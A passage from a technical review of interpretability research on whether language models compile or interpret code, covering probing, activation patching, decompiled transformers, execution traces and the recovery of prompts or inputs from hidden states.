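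Every model analysed in this way matched one of the two algorithms. Probing results supported this, since with each additional layer the probes could read the final order for exponentially longer sequences. None of the models seemed to go through the shuffles one at a time, as expected for long sequences, because the main model, Pythia-160M, has only 12 layers. More surprisingly, none used the fully parallel method that exists for three objects.

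Some models learned a purely associative algorithm and others learned one with a parity shortcut, even when their training runs differed only in the order of the data. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the purely associative algorithm, which also generalised better overall. Models with the parity shortcut still got the parity right on sequences that were too long for them to track the full order correctly.

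Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary for the two algorithms but don't prove that a network uses them. They probed for the order so far and its parity, but not for merged stretches such as lines 3–4, so the evidence that networks hold maps comes mainly from patching. The networks had also trained on 900,000 sequences of this kind. An ordinary transformer can therefore learn to merge steps, but we don't know whether a general language model does so when it reads an unfamiliar program.

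### Programs that merge cheaply

Merging saves work only when the merged step is about as simple as the steps that went into it. Two shuffles, for example, always merge into another shuffle. The same is true of the running example, where each line has the form px + q and needs only the two numbers (p, q). Applying (p, q) and then (r, s) gives (rp, rq + s). The example's lines are (1, 3), (2, 0) and (1, −1), so the first two merge into (2, 6) and all three into (2, 5), which is 2x + 5. A thousand lines of this kind would still merge into two numbers, although the numbers might be very large. Assigning a constant is even easier to merge, since `x = 5` overwrites whatever earlier lines did to x.

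Many ordinary operations don't combine into one simple step. If each line replaces x with x² + 1, two lines give x⁴ + 2x² + 2 and ten give a polynomial of degree 1,024. Ten `if` statements in a row can produce up to 1,024 cases. When a program writes to an array at an index it has just calculated, the merged step has to allow for every possible index. If the number of times a loop runs depends on the input, a model generally can't unroll it in advance.

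The steps of any program with finitely many states can be merged into a table that lists the final state for each starting state. But ten 32-bit variables have 2³²⁰ possible states, so the table is usually too large to store. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) grades finite problems by how their steps combine, not by how many states they have, so a program in an easy class can still need an enormous table. The easiest class has only writes that no later step changes. The next also lets a program overwrite a variable with a given value, and the one after that allows limited interaction between variables. The hardest class allows any finite state tracking.

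If a compiled program keeps every step, the model still has to run them one after another in its remaining layers. A model that answers immediately can therefore run a long program from a compiled state only if it can merge enough of the steps with little computation.

### Programs in the weights

Everything above concerns programs that a network reads as input. A network's weights can also contain a program, as in the Tracr networks, and the input text is then only that program's data. Only programs in the input bear directly on whether models compile the code they read.

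Huang and colleagues looked for programs in the weights by *decompiling* small transformers, or turning them back into readable code. They used a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. One operation selects positions, as attention does, another averages the values at those positions, and a third transforms each position separately, as the feed-forward part of a layer does. The first stage of the method translates a network into RASP exactly if a linear operation can replace the network's normalisation steps. One network with four layers and four heads per layer became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

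The second stage removes lines that hardly affect the output, then replaces learned tables of numbers with simple rules such as "attend to the previous position". For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the 16 million lines to three. The three-line program computes each character's share of the string and outputs the character with the largest share. A one-layer network trained on the same task gave a 56-line program, which was reduced to an equivalent of the three-line one. For a network that sorts numbers, the recovered program repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the one it has just written.

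The researchers trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted decompilation as successful if a program matched the network's full output on at least 90% of inputs.

| Type of task | Network worked on longer inputs | Program recovered | Network failed on longer inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as copying and sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
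| Formal languages such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The success rate is for favourable cases, because for each task the researchers kept the network that did best on long inputs. Still, these were ordinary transformers trained in the usual way, so the result is good evidence that small ones sometimes learn short, readable programs. The failures show that a network can do well on inputs like its training data without containing any short program that this method can find.

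Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, made extraction easier by designing a network for it, the Discrete Transformer. It keeps a list of separate numbers in place of a dense vector. Each attention head ends up copying one number from one place, and each small feed-forward unit usually combines just two. Software then tests what each head copies and searches for a formula that fits each unit. For the larger of two successive inputs, it recovered

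max(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) = xₜ₋₁ + ReLU(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When the researchers removed the feed-forward units, the network learned to find the maximum by attention alone. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks. But the researchers had left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, and the architecture was built to produce readable programs. This is therefore weaker evidence about what ordinary transformers learn than Huang and colleagues' result.

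There is less evidence for large language models. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model amounts to a simple RASP program, though it might contain small ones for particular tasks. Their program for copying is the same as an *induction head*, a mechanism that other researchers have found in real language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to write Python programs that predict which tokens attention heads attend to. Replacing a quarter of the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B with these programs raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16% on average. The programs describe only what the heads attend to, which is far from describing how a model runs code.

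### Transformers built to run programs

A network can run a program given in its input if its weights contain an interpreter. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues set a transformer's weights by hand in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* so that its input works like a punch card, holding both instructions and memory. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends this design to 22 kinds of instruction in eight layers. The first layer fetches the current instruction, the next two fetch its operands and the fourth subtracts. The rest store the result, choose the next instruction and clean up rounding errors. Each forward pass carries out exactly one instruction, and software feeds the output back in as the next input until the program ends. Turkcan's machine runs a 284-instruction Sudoku solver this way.

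In March 2026, the company Percepta published a design closer to a language model. According to Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026), it runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. An ordinary compiler first turns the C code into WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set, which the transformer receives as tokens. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains that the transformer's seven layers contain a WebAssembly interpreter, which writes out every step of the execution. To add 3 and 5, it writes a 3, a 5 and then an 8, with short notes about how the stack of stored values changes. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

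The machine can't erase what it has written, so it finds the current contents of memory by looking back at earlier tokens. To read the value stored at address i, it can use the query (i, 1) and give each entry for address j the key (2j, −j²). Their dot product is 2ij − j², which equals i² − (i − j)². This is largest when j = i, so attention picks out the right address. Because the keys have only two numbers each, a geometric shortcut can find the best match without checking every earlier token. This makes very long executions practical, and Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor.

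These machines prove that transformers can run programs reliably. They interpret programs, executing at most one instruction per forward pass, and in Percepta's case conventional software compiles the program beforehand. Because engineers constructed the weights, the machines can't show what a network would learn from reading code. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes two projects by other engineers, QwenPU and Qwenputer, that compile a processor into an existing language model, Qwen3.5-4B. Success there would be evidence about the added processor, not about what Qwen had learned.

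### Where learned execution goes wrong

Code world models learn from examples to write out a program's execution. Copet and colleagues trained one, CWM, on records of Python programs that list each executed line with the values of all the variables at that point. Rahmani (2026) studied its mistakes in *Debugging Code World Models*. CWM predicted the right output for 85.0% of 800 short programs in the benchmark CruxEval-O, and for 91.4% of 723 cases based on another benchmark, HumanEval. Some of the failures occurred because programs with long loops produced traces that reached the 8,000-token limit before they finished.

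Text strings caused far more errors. They made up 46% of the correct outputs in CruxEval-O but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani also tested simple functions nested inside one another. With five functions, CWM made no mistakes on numbers, lists and other non-string data, though the sample was only ten programs per type. On strings, its accuracy fell from 75% with two functions to 25% with five. The individual string functions averaged 95.3% accuracy, so if errors were independent, accuracy with five would have been about 79%. Rahmani attributes the extra errors to tokenisation. For example, the separator "-." is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear when the model reads "a-.-.b", so the model has trouble finding the separator.

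Some errors may instead come from the model computing too much between written steps. In programs that CWM had gotten wrong, Rahmani rewrote nested expressions as separate assignments and some string operations as explicit loops, so that more intermediate values appeared in the trace. Accuracy on CruxEval-O rose to 90.4%. He rewrote only the failed programs, so this figure doesn't include any new errors that rewriting the others might have caused.

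Finally, Rahmani gave CWM the five-object shuffling problem as Python code, with up to 128 lines. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, even though it wrote out all five values after every line. Its first mistake was usually in copying the next line of the program, rather than in working out the values. In one example with three variables, the next line assigned `b, a, c`, but CWM wrote `c, a, b` and then computed the values from that. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, accuracy at 128 lines was 90%, so CWM could carry out the shuffles themselves. Copying errors may be less common in ordinary code, where lines look less alike. Percepta's machine avoids them because its weights keep an exact count of which instruction comes next, whereas CWM had to learn to track its position from examples.

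## Whether variable values and outputs are computed inside the model

CWM writes the value of every variable into its trace, so anyone can check the intermediate steps. A model that answers immediately leaves no such record. If it answers that the three-line program returns 13 when x is 4, the intermediate values 7 and 14 may exist in its hidden states, and researchers have to look for them there.

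### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), which first appeared in 2023, began this line of work. It uses part of Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles. This version has five commands: move forward, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. It has no loops or conditions, so each command leads from one state of the grid to exactly one next state.

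They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each training text contained five starting grids, the five grids the program turned them into, and then the program, but never the grids in between. Given five new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

Jin and Rinard averaged the model's hidden states over its layers as it wrote each command. They trained probes to predict three facts about the robot at that point in the program from these averages: which way it faced, how far it was from its starting place and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. In the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose together with the share of correct programs. Jin and Rinard also report that the hidden states predict future states of the robot, but the evidence for this is weak. Two commands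 ahead, their best probe scored 77%, while assuming that nothing would change scored 76%. One command ahead, that assumption was more accurate than the probe.

The hidden states might contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and a probe trained on the right answers could have learned to run the commands itself. To test this, the researchers kept the hidden states but changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn right" and "turn left" swapped meanings. In the other, every command got a new meaning, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They reran the model's programs under the new rules and trained new probes to read the resulting states from the original hidden states. If the hidden states held only the grids and commands, a probe should learn the new rules as easily as the old ones.

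| Type of probe | Ordinary meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Network with two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes always did worse, which is evidence that the hidden states reflect the ordinary meanings. The drop was small when only left and right were swapped. Jin and Rinard expected this because the robot's new path is mostly a mirror image of the old one, so a probe can easily derive one from the other.

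The larger drop is harder to interpret. Under the ordinary rules, the two marker commands don't affect any of the three facts, but under the changed rules every command turns or moves the robot, so a probe has more to compute. The prompt also shows the final grids under the ordinary rules, and a hidden state that retained them would help the original probe most. The control makes it unlikely that the probes did all the computation, but it can't measure how much the model did.

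It also leaves open whether the model uses these states. Jin and Rinard changed the rules that the probes had to learn, but they never changed a hidden state to see whether the model would write a different program. A follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), treats the unseen grids as variables in a causal model, but the causal model describes how the training data was generated. The experiment doesn't show whether the model compiles programs either. The starting grids come before the program, so the model can interpret the program by updating the robot's position after each command.

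### Following a value through the network

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did change hidden states, in a network that runs even simpler programs. Each program has 16 assignments and a question. A shortened one might look like this:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8. To find it, the network has to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore the others. A 12-layer transformer with 38 million parameters, trained on 450,000 such programs, answered more than 99.9% of new ones correctly.

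To trace the 8, the researchers patched in hidden states from a run with a different digit in its place and checked whether the answer changed to the new digit. The value appeared on the right-hand side of each assignment in the chain, first at the 8, then at the b in `q = b`, then at the q in `z = q`. Attention heads in layers 6 and 7 made the first of these moves, heads in layers 7 to 9 made the next two, and heads in layer 11 moved the value to the answer position. In chains of four assignments, the researchers could not trace the value past the second assignment.

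The network must have determined that q is 8 from the program alone, before the question appears, because a position cannot use information from later ones. Ordinary compilers do something similar, called constant propagation, when they replace `q = b` with `q = 8`. The transformer therefore performs a small piece of compilation, although it only copies digits and never calculates with them.

The same network also relies on a shortcut. Partway through training, it got 56% of programs right, largely by answering with the digit from the first or second line, which is often where a long chain begins. The finished network still sends the first line's digit almost directly to the answer position, but overrides that digit when it's wrong. Finding a shortcut in a network therefore doesn't rule out proper tracking, or vice versa.

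*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) studies variables in a general language model, GPT-OSS-20b. Each prompt defines two functions, `change` and `alter`, and two short lists of letters, `x` and `y`, then calls one function on one list. For example, if `change` adds a Q to the front of a list and `y` is S, M, V, then `change(y)` returns Q, S, M, V. The model answered more than 96% of these prompts correctly.

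McCoy and colleagues propose that a hidden state is a sum of pairs. Each pair joins a *filler*, such as the letter M, to a *role*, such as "second letter of the list in y". They write the state as

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ and rᵢ are vectors for a filler and its role, ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and W and b turn the result into a vector of the right size. They fitted this formula to the model's hidden states. Then they replaced the states at the tokens that varied between prompts, in every layer, with the formula's approximations. The model's accuracy hardly changed. The version that worked best gave each token's state a pair for that token and for every token before it, with roles based on the structure of the code.

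A sum is easy to edit, because one can subtract "M as second letter of y" and add another letter in the same role. The researchers made 100 edits of each of several types and checked whether the model answered as if the code had been different. It did so 99% of the time when they changed a letter in a list, 96% when they changed which list the function received, and 95% when they changed which function the code called or moved a letter from one list to the other. When they changed the called function, the model applied the other function to the same list, so the edited states behaved more like the pointers to records in *Latent Assembly* than like finished answers.

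GPT-OSS therefore keeps track of what belongs to which variable and uses that information. On this task, it also seems to parse the code in advance, as a compiler does first, and to run it only when it has to answer. The formula adds up separate contributions from the tokens of the code and has no term for the result of applying a function to a list. Since the model can answer from hidden states built with this formula, it apparently doesn't need to have reversed a list, for example, by the end of the code, and can do that while it produces the answer. The original hidden states may contain more than the formula captures, but the model evidently doesn't need the extra information to answer.

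### Facts that hold on every run

A compiler can't determine the value of y in the three-line program before x is given, but it can determine that y will be a number and will always have a value. Facts like these depend only on the program, so a model could work them out in advance for any input.

The interpretability group dmodel studied one such fact, *nullability*, which is whether a variable might hold nothing, like `None` in Python. A search function may return `None` when it finds no match, and code that uses the result without checking will then crash on some inputs and work on others. The group had models of various sizes, at various stages of training, complete 15 small programs that involved such values. The models learned to handle nullable values within a small stretch of code before they learned to follow them through a whole program. The group could also extract an internal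 representation of nullability, which developed as models got larger and trained for longer. Fifteen programs is a very small test, but the order of learning suggests that the difficult part is following a fact from one part of a program to another, which a compiler also has to do.

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models represent a variable's *role*, which is how its value behaves as the program runs. For example, a stepper goes through a predictable series of values, a gatherer accumulates a total, and a most-wanted holder keeps the best value found so far. The researchers wrote software to label eleven roles in 126,926 source files, then trained probes on five models with up to 12 billion parameters. The probes distinguished variables with a given role from similar variables without it, with an AUC of about 0.91. Giving the variable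 a neutral name lowered the AUC by less than 0.02, so the probes weren't relying only on names like `total`.

The probes did less well when an edit to the code removed a variable's role. They scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, while a simple classifier given only the characters of the preceding code did so in 75%. When used for yes-or-no classification, the probes still assigned the role to 68–71% of the edited variables. Much of what they detect is probably how code around such variables usually looks, which is closer to recognition than to working out what the variable does.

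Vasson and colleagues also pushed hidden states towards a particular variable role while models wrote code. This often changed a variable's role in the resulting program, but often broke the program too. Among programs that still passed their tests, these pushes produced the intended changes no more reliably than random pushes did. The models may use the information in some form, but these interventions don't show that they do.

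### When an answer becomes usable

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked program outputs, rather than variable values, through the layers of 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They generated 24,300 short Python programs, 4,050 in each of six families. Every program has a single-digit answer, and every prompt ends with a comment like `# The value of result is "`, so the next token should be the answer. They took two measurements after each layer, at the last token of the prompt.

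The first is *availability*, which means that a linear probe can read the answer from the hidden state. The probe chooses among the ten digits and an eleventh option for states that don't indicate any one digit.

*Readiness* measures whether the model can use that state. The researchers transplant the hidden state after a given layer into the same layer of a second run, whose prompt contains only the final comment and no code. The remaining layers then produce the answer. This prompt alone makes the model favour some digits, especially 1, so the researchers subtract the scores it produces without a transplant. They call the answer ready at the first layer where both the transplant and the probe give the correct digit.

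By the last token, the model has read both the program and its input, so the transplanted state can carry the finished digit even with the code removed. Readiness is therefore evidence that the model has computed an output, but it doesn't show whether the model compiled the program to do so.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, answers became ready an average of 10.7 layers after they became available. Chen and colleagues call this interval *brewing*. Across the 16 models, it took up between 24% and 42% of the layers. A probe can therefore find an answer many layers before the rest of the model can use it, at least when the code has been removed. This is a good reason to be careful with results that rest on probes alone, such as Jin and Rinard's.

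The definition accounts for part of this gap, because readiness requires a correct probe and so can never come before availability. Availability also comes early, on average after 10% to 19% of the layers, depending on the family of programs. In a 28-layer model, that is around the third to fifth layer, which leaves few layers for computing several steps in sequence. Some of these early successes are probably good guesses based on the digits in the code. The researchers checked for lucky hits by requiring the correct digit in three consecutive layers, and the gap stayed at about ten layers, but a good guess that stayed the same across layers would also pass this check.

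The two measurements and the model's final answer give four possible outcomes:

- *Resolved*: the answer becomes ready and the model gives it.
- *Overprocessed*: the answer becomes ready, but the model ends up giving a wrong one.
- *Misresolved*: the answer is available but never ready, and the late layers settle on a wrong digit.
- *Unresolved*: the answer is available but never ready, and the late layers don't settle on any digit.

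For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B the outcomes divide as follows, leaving out the few programs (at most 6% in any family) whose answer was never available:

| What the program does | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a value along unchanged | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Chooses between branches | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Updates variables in a loop | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
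| Makes the same updates without a loop | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |
| Calls functions inside functions | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |
| Does arithmetic in several steps | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |

The model moves values well but is much worse at changing them. It also fails in different ways as programs get harder. When the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four, the resolved share fell from 42.6% to 12.6%, and the overprocessed share rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. The answer still became available at about the same depth, but in many of these runs the model had a usable correct answer partway through and then lost it.

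Nested function calls had an even larger effect. Going from one level of calls to three cut the resolved share from 61.1% to 2.5% and raised the unresolved share from 19.1% to 57.4%. Chen and colleagues think the main problem occurs before the answer becomes ready, since the share of answers that ever became ready fell from about 79% to 40%, as one would expect if the model ran out of layers. But the figures also imply that the overprocessed share roughly doubled, from about 18% to 37%, so deeper calls seem to cause both problems.

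The researchers tested these categories by intervening. For overprocessed programs, they blended the hidden state from the layer where the answer first became ready into the state two layers later, at a weight of 30%. This corrected an average of 48% of the wrong answers. It also spoiled between 4% and 40% of the answers that had been right, depending on the family. Still, so many corrections would be hard to explain if the earlier state contained nothing useful. For unresolved programs, blending in the state from the layer where the answer first became available, this time close to the end of the model, corrected 22% to 38%. Most stayed wrong, probably because they needed further computation that the model never did.

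### The same updates with and without a loop

Two of the six families contain the same computations written in different ways. This comparison bears most directly on compilation. Chen and colleagues chose it because a 2025 study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had found that writing out loops lowered models' accuracy more than any other semantics-preserving change it tried. The pair below follows the pattern of one of theirs, with new names and numbers. The first program uses a loop:

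```
def run(count, p, q):
    for _ in range(count):
        p, q = q, p + 1
    return p

answer = run(4, 2, 6)
```

The second is the unrolled version:

```
def run():
    p, q = 2, 6
    p, q = q, p + 1
    p, q = q, p + 1
    p, q = q, p + 1
    p, q = q, p + 1
    return p

answer = run()
```

In both the loop and the unrolled program, the pair (p, q) starts at (2, 6) and goes through (6, 3), (3, 7) and (7, 4) to (4, 8), so the answer is 4. Answers became available at similar depths in both families, but less often in the unrolled programs, where 34.9% were unresolved, compared with 23.8% of the loops. The difference was largest for programs that, like this one, update two variables together.

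A compiler could reduce both programs to something much shorter. Two updates add 1 to each variable, so four updates add 2, and the answer is the starting value of p plus 2. A model that merged the updates would have the same compiled form for both programs, and should do equally well on them. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B evidently doesn't do this reliably. This counts against the strong claim that the model reduces a program to what it computes, however it is written. It doesn't refute compilation in general, because compilers can produce different code for equivalent programs.

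The two programs also differ in where the starting values appear. In the loop version, the model reads the function before it sees the 2, the 6 and the number of repetitions, whereas in the unrolled version the starting values come first. The model did worse on the unrolled version, although a model that interpreted the code line by line should do better on it, because each update can build on the values above it. Perhaps the model does some useful work on the loop before it sees the values, which would be a form of compilation. Simpler explanations are that the values in the loop version appear right before the question, where they are easy to find, and that programmers write loops far more often than they repeat a line four times. Testing an unrolled function that receives its starting values in the last line, as the loop does, would help to separate these possibilities.

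To find out where the two versions part ways inside the model, the researchers examined 107 pairs with two variables. The paired runs stayed close up to layer 21. After that, the loop run increasingly favoured the correct digit, as measured by its *logit*, the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The difference came mainly from the feed-forward parts of the late layers. The researchers therefore copied parts of the loop run into 70 unrolled runs that had given a wrong answer:

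| What they copied | Share of the logit gap closed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward outputs of layers 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output of layer 26 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Attention output of layer 26 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output of layer 26 from an unrelated program | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

Closing most of the gap corrected fewer than a fifth of the answers, because in the other cases some wrong token still had a higher score. The comparison with the unrelated program is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers copied only one layer from it and didn't report the effect of copying two. The fair comparison is with the second row, where the matched loop closed twice as much of the gap as the unrelated program but corrected just one answer.

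The transplant doesn't show what the copied outputs contained. Both programs in a pair return the same digit, so the outputs copied from the loop run may simply have carried that digit into the unrolled run. A transplant from a loop with different starting values could show whether they instead carried a better way of running the program. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion about the late layers to this model and these two-variable programs. The limit is reasonable because, when they studied how models lose a correct answer, late attention was mainly responsible in some model families and late feed-forward parts in others.

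### Longer programs and larger models

The programs in all these experiments are short, and most of the answers fit in a single token. Chen and colleagues tested 200 programs with two-digit answers. The second digit went through a similar brewing interval if the first was correct, but a wrong first digit disturbed what followed. A model runs a new forward pass for each token of an answer, so it might compute a long output piece by piece and never hold all of it in one hidden state. GPT-OSS may well do this with its lists of letters.

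The models are also small compared with the strongest current ones. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on 200 CruxEval-O problems, which have functions of up to 13 lines, without letting them reason in text. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 50.5% right, and none of the others exceeded 55%. Larger models in the Qwen2.5-Coder series resolved more of the one-digit programs and left fewer unresolved, but they still lost many answers that had been ready. A much stronger model might keep those answers, or it might fail in the same way on longer programs.

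Training also makes a large difference to how well models predict program outputs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes an experiment from the development of CWM in which adding execution traces to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model raised its output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing problems in real software, barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. The paper's own benchmark tests whether models can predict outputs and intermediate values in longer runs of real programs. But the models may reason in text first, so a correct value doesn't have to come from a single forward pass.

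Few researchers have looked for variable values in the hidden states of models that read ordinary code. Silva and colleagues probed only for properties of the whole program, and the probes in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* may have detected only values already visible in the prompt.

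## What it means to invert a program's representation

The experiments so far all ran programs forwards, from code and an input to a value. The claim also says that a model can run its internal form of a program backwards. Researchers use the word "invert" for several different things, and the three-line program can illustrate them:

- *Prompt recovery*: given the hidden states that a model produced while reading the program, work out the text it read.
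- *Program inversion*: given the program and its output 13, work out the input 4.
- *Shared structure*: use one internal representation of the program to get from 4 to 13 and also from 13 to 4.

The claim needs shared structure. The best-established result is about prompt recovery, which has almost nothing to do with what programs do.

### Recovering the prompt from hidden states

Several parts of a transformer can give the same result for different vectors, so one might expect some prompts to end in identical hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Let r(s; θ) be the last layer's hidden state at the final token of a prompt s, in a model with parameters θ. Then, with probability one,

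s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts that fit in the model's context. A function like this, which never gives two different inputs the same output, is *injective*. The probability refers to the random values that the parameters have before training. The theorem assumes that these values come from a continuous distribution and that training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The common activation function GELU qualifies, but ReLU doesn't, because it has a corner at zero.

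The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's parameters, θ. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. A single choice of parameters that gives the two prompts different hidden states rules out the first possibility. The proof constructs one by making an attention head attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Random parameters therefore have zero probability of causing a collision, where both prompts have the same hidden state. A training step can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but it can't flatten a region with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't create collisions either.

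*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) states the result for each layer separately. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends it to a model's next-token probabilities and repeats the caveat that the proof is about real numbers, while actual models use numbers of limited precision. This matters for long prompts. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ combinations. There are more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than that, so some of them must share a final hidden state, although nobody is likely to find such a pair by chance.

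Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, some of them Python code, which gave about 5 billion pairs. They counted two hidden states as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no collisions. They report distances for twelve models, from GPT-2 Small to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, though their abstract mentions six. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two hidden states were 0.62 apart. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. For Gemma3-1B this meant more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. Rounding the weights of several models to four bits didn't produce any either.

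The paper also presents an algorithm, SipIt, which recovers a prompt from the hidden states that one layer produced at every position. It relies on the fact that the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position:

1. Run the model on a candidate for the first token and compare the resulting hidden state with the recorded one.
2. If they differ, try another candidate. If they match, keep the token.
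3. Add a candidate for the next token to the recovered text, run the model again and compare the hidden states at the new position.
4. Continue until the last position.

SipIt needs at most T|V| attempts to recover a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of |V| tokens. For 20 tokens in GPT-2, that is about a million. It usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, taking 28 seconds on average, whereas trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. The final hidden state alone also determines the prompt in theory, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

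None of this shows that a model understands programs. The theorem applies even to a model with random parameters that has never seen code. Such a model gives the three-line program its own hidden state but can't run it. A model that only stored a copy of the text would be injective too. Injectivity also means that the three lines and a bare `return 2*x + 5` produce different hidden states, although their simplest compiled form is the same. A model could still represent that shared form, but only alongside details that differ between the two texts.

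Suppose a prompt contains the program and the statement that it returned 13. SipIt would recover exactly that text from the hidden states. It wouldn't find the 4, because the prompt didn't contain it. SipIt is also separate software that runs the model forwards many times, so its success doesn't mean that the model itself can invert anything.

Prompt recovery works only on hidden states that come from real text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports that steering a model by altering its hidden states almost surely produces states that no prompt could produce. This complicates Monperrus's proposal to shift a hidden state towards a corrected program and then decode it. The shifted state would probably not correspond exactly to any program, so the decoder would have to return an approximate match.

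### Recovering an input from an output

For a function f, the *preimage* of an output y is the set of all inputs that produce it:

f⁻¹(y) = {x : f(x) = y}

For f(x) = 2x + 5 on whole numbers, the preimage of 13 contains only 4. The preimage of 12 is empty, because 2x would have to be 7. The preimage also depends on the type of number. If the program used 8-bit integers, which start again at 0 after 255, the preimage of 13 would also contain 132.

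Sorting usually has many possible inputs for each output. Six different lists sort to [1, 2, 3], and 3,628,800 lists sort to any given sorted list of ten different numbers. Sorting discards the original order, so even a perfect internal representation of the sorting program couldn't recover it from the output. But finding one input that works is easy, because a sorted list sorts to itself. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* that even addition has this ambiguity, since infinitely many pairs of numbers have the same sum.

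A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length output. A message that produces a given output is called a preimage of that output. The function should be preimage resistant, which NIST's *Preimage resistance* defines to mean that finding a preimage of a randomly chosen output is computationally infeasible. Someone who sees only the output of a hashed message should have no practical way to find a preimage, even though one exists.

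The hash function SHA-256 shows why reversing a program line by line can fail. It processes a short message in 64 steps. Anyone who knows which piece of the message went into a step can undo that step, but someone starting from the output doesn't know the message. The first 16 steps use one piece each, and every later step uses a mixture of earlier pieces, so guesses that work for one step also have to fit the others. Wain (2026) attacks versions with fewer steps in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*. With 19 steps, finding a preimage for a chosen output typically takes about 20 seconds on one processor core, after 18 seconds of preparation. With 20 steps, it takes about 191 hours on a ten-core machine. The attacks that Wain lists for 24 to 47 steps would need at least 2²⁴⁰ evaluations, and none of these attacks threatens the full 64 steps. As with multiplying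 large primes, having a perfect compiled form of SHA-256 would not be enough to run it backwards.

### Why no method inverts every program

In one sense, a general method exists. John McCarthy's *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, published in 1956, describes a machine that tries possible inputs in turn, looking for one that gives the required output. The machine runs the program on each input for a limited number of steps and later returns to it with a higher limit, so an input on which the program never finishes can't block the search. The machine eventually finds a suitable input if there is one, but otherwise it searches forever, and no procedure can tell in every case whether such an input exists. McCarthy called the method extremely inefficient and compared it to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays.

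Maveli and colleagues show that inverting even a very simple program can run into this limit. Let A be any procedure that takes a question x and returns an answer z. A second program, B(x) = (x, A(x)), returns the question together with the answer. B is trivial to invert because its inverse, C(x, z) = x, only has to drop the answer. But inverting C means producing the answer from the question, which is what A does.

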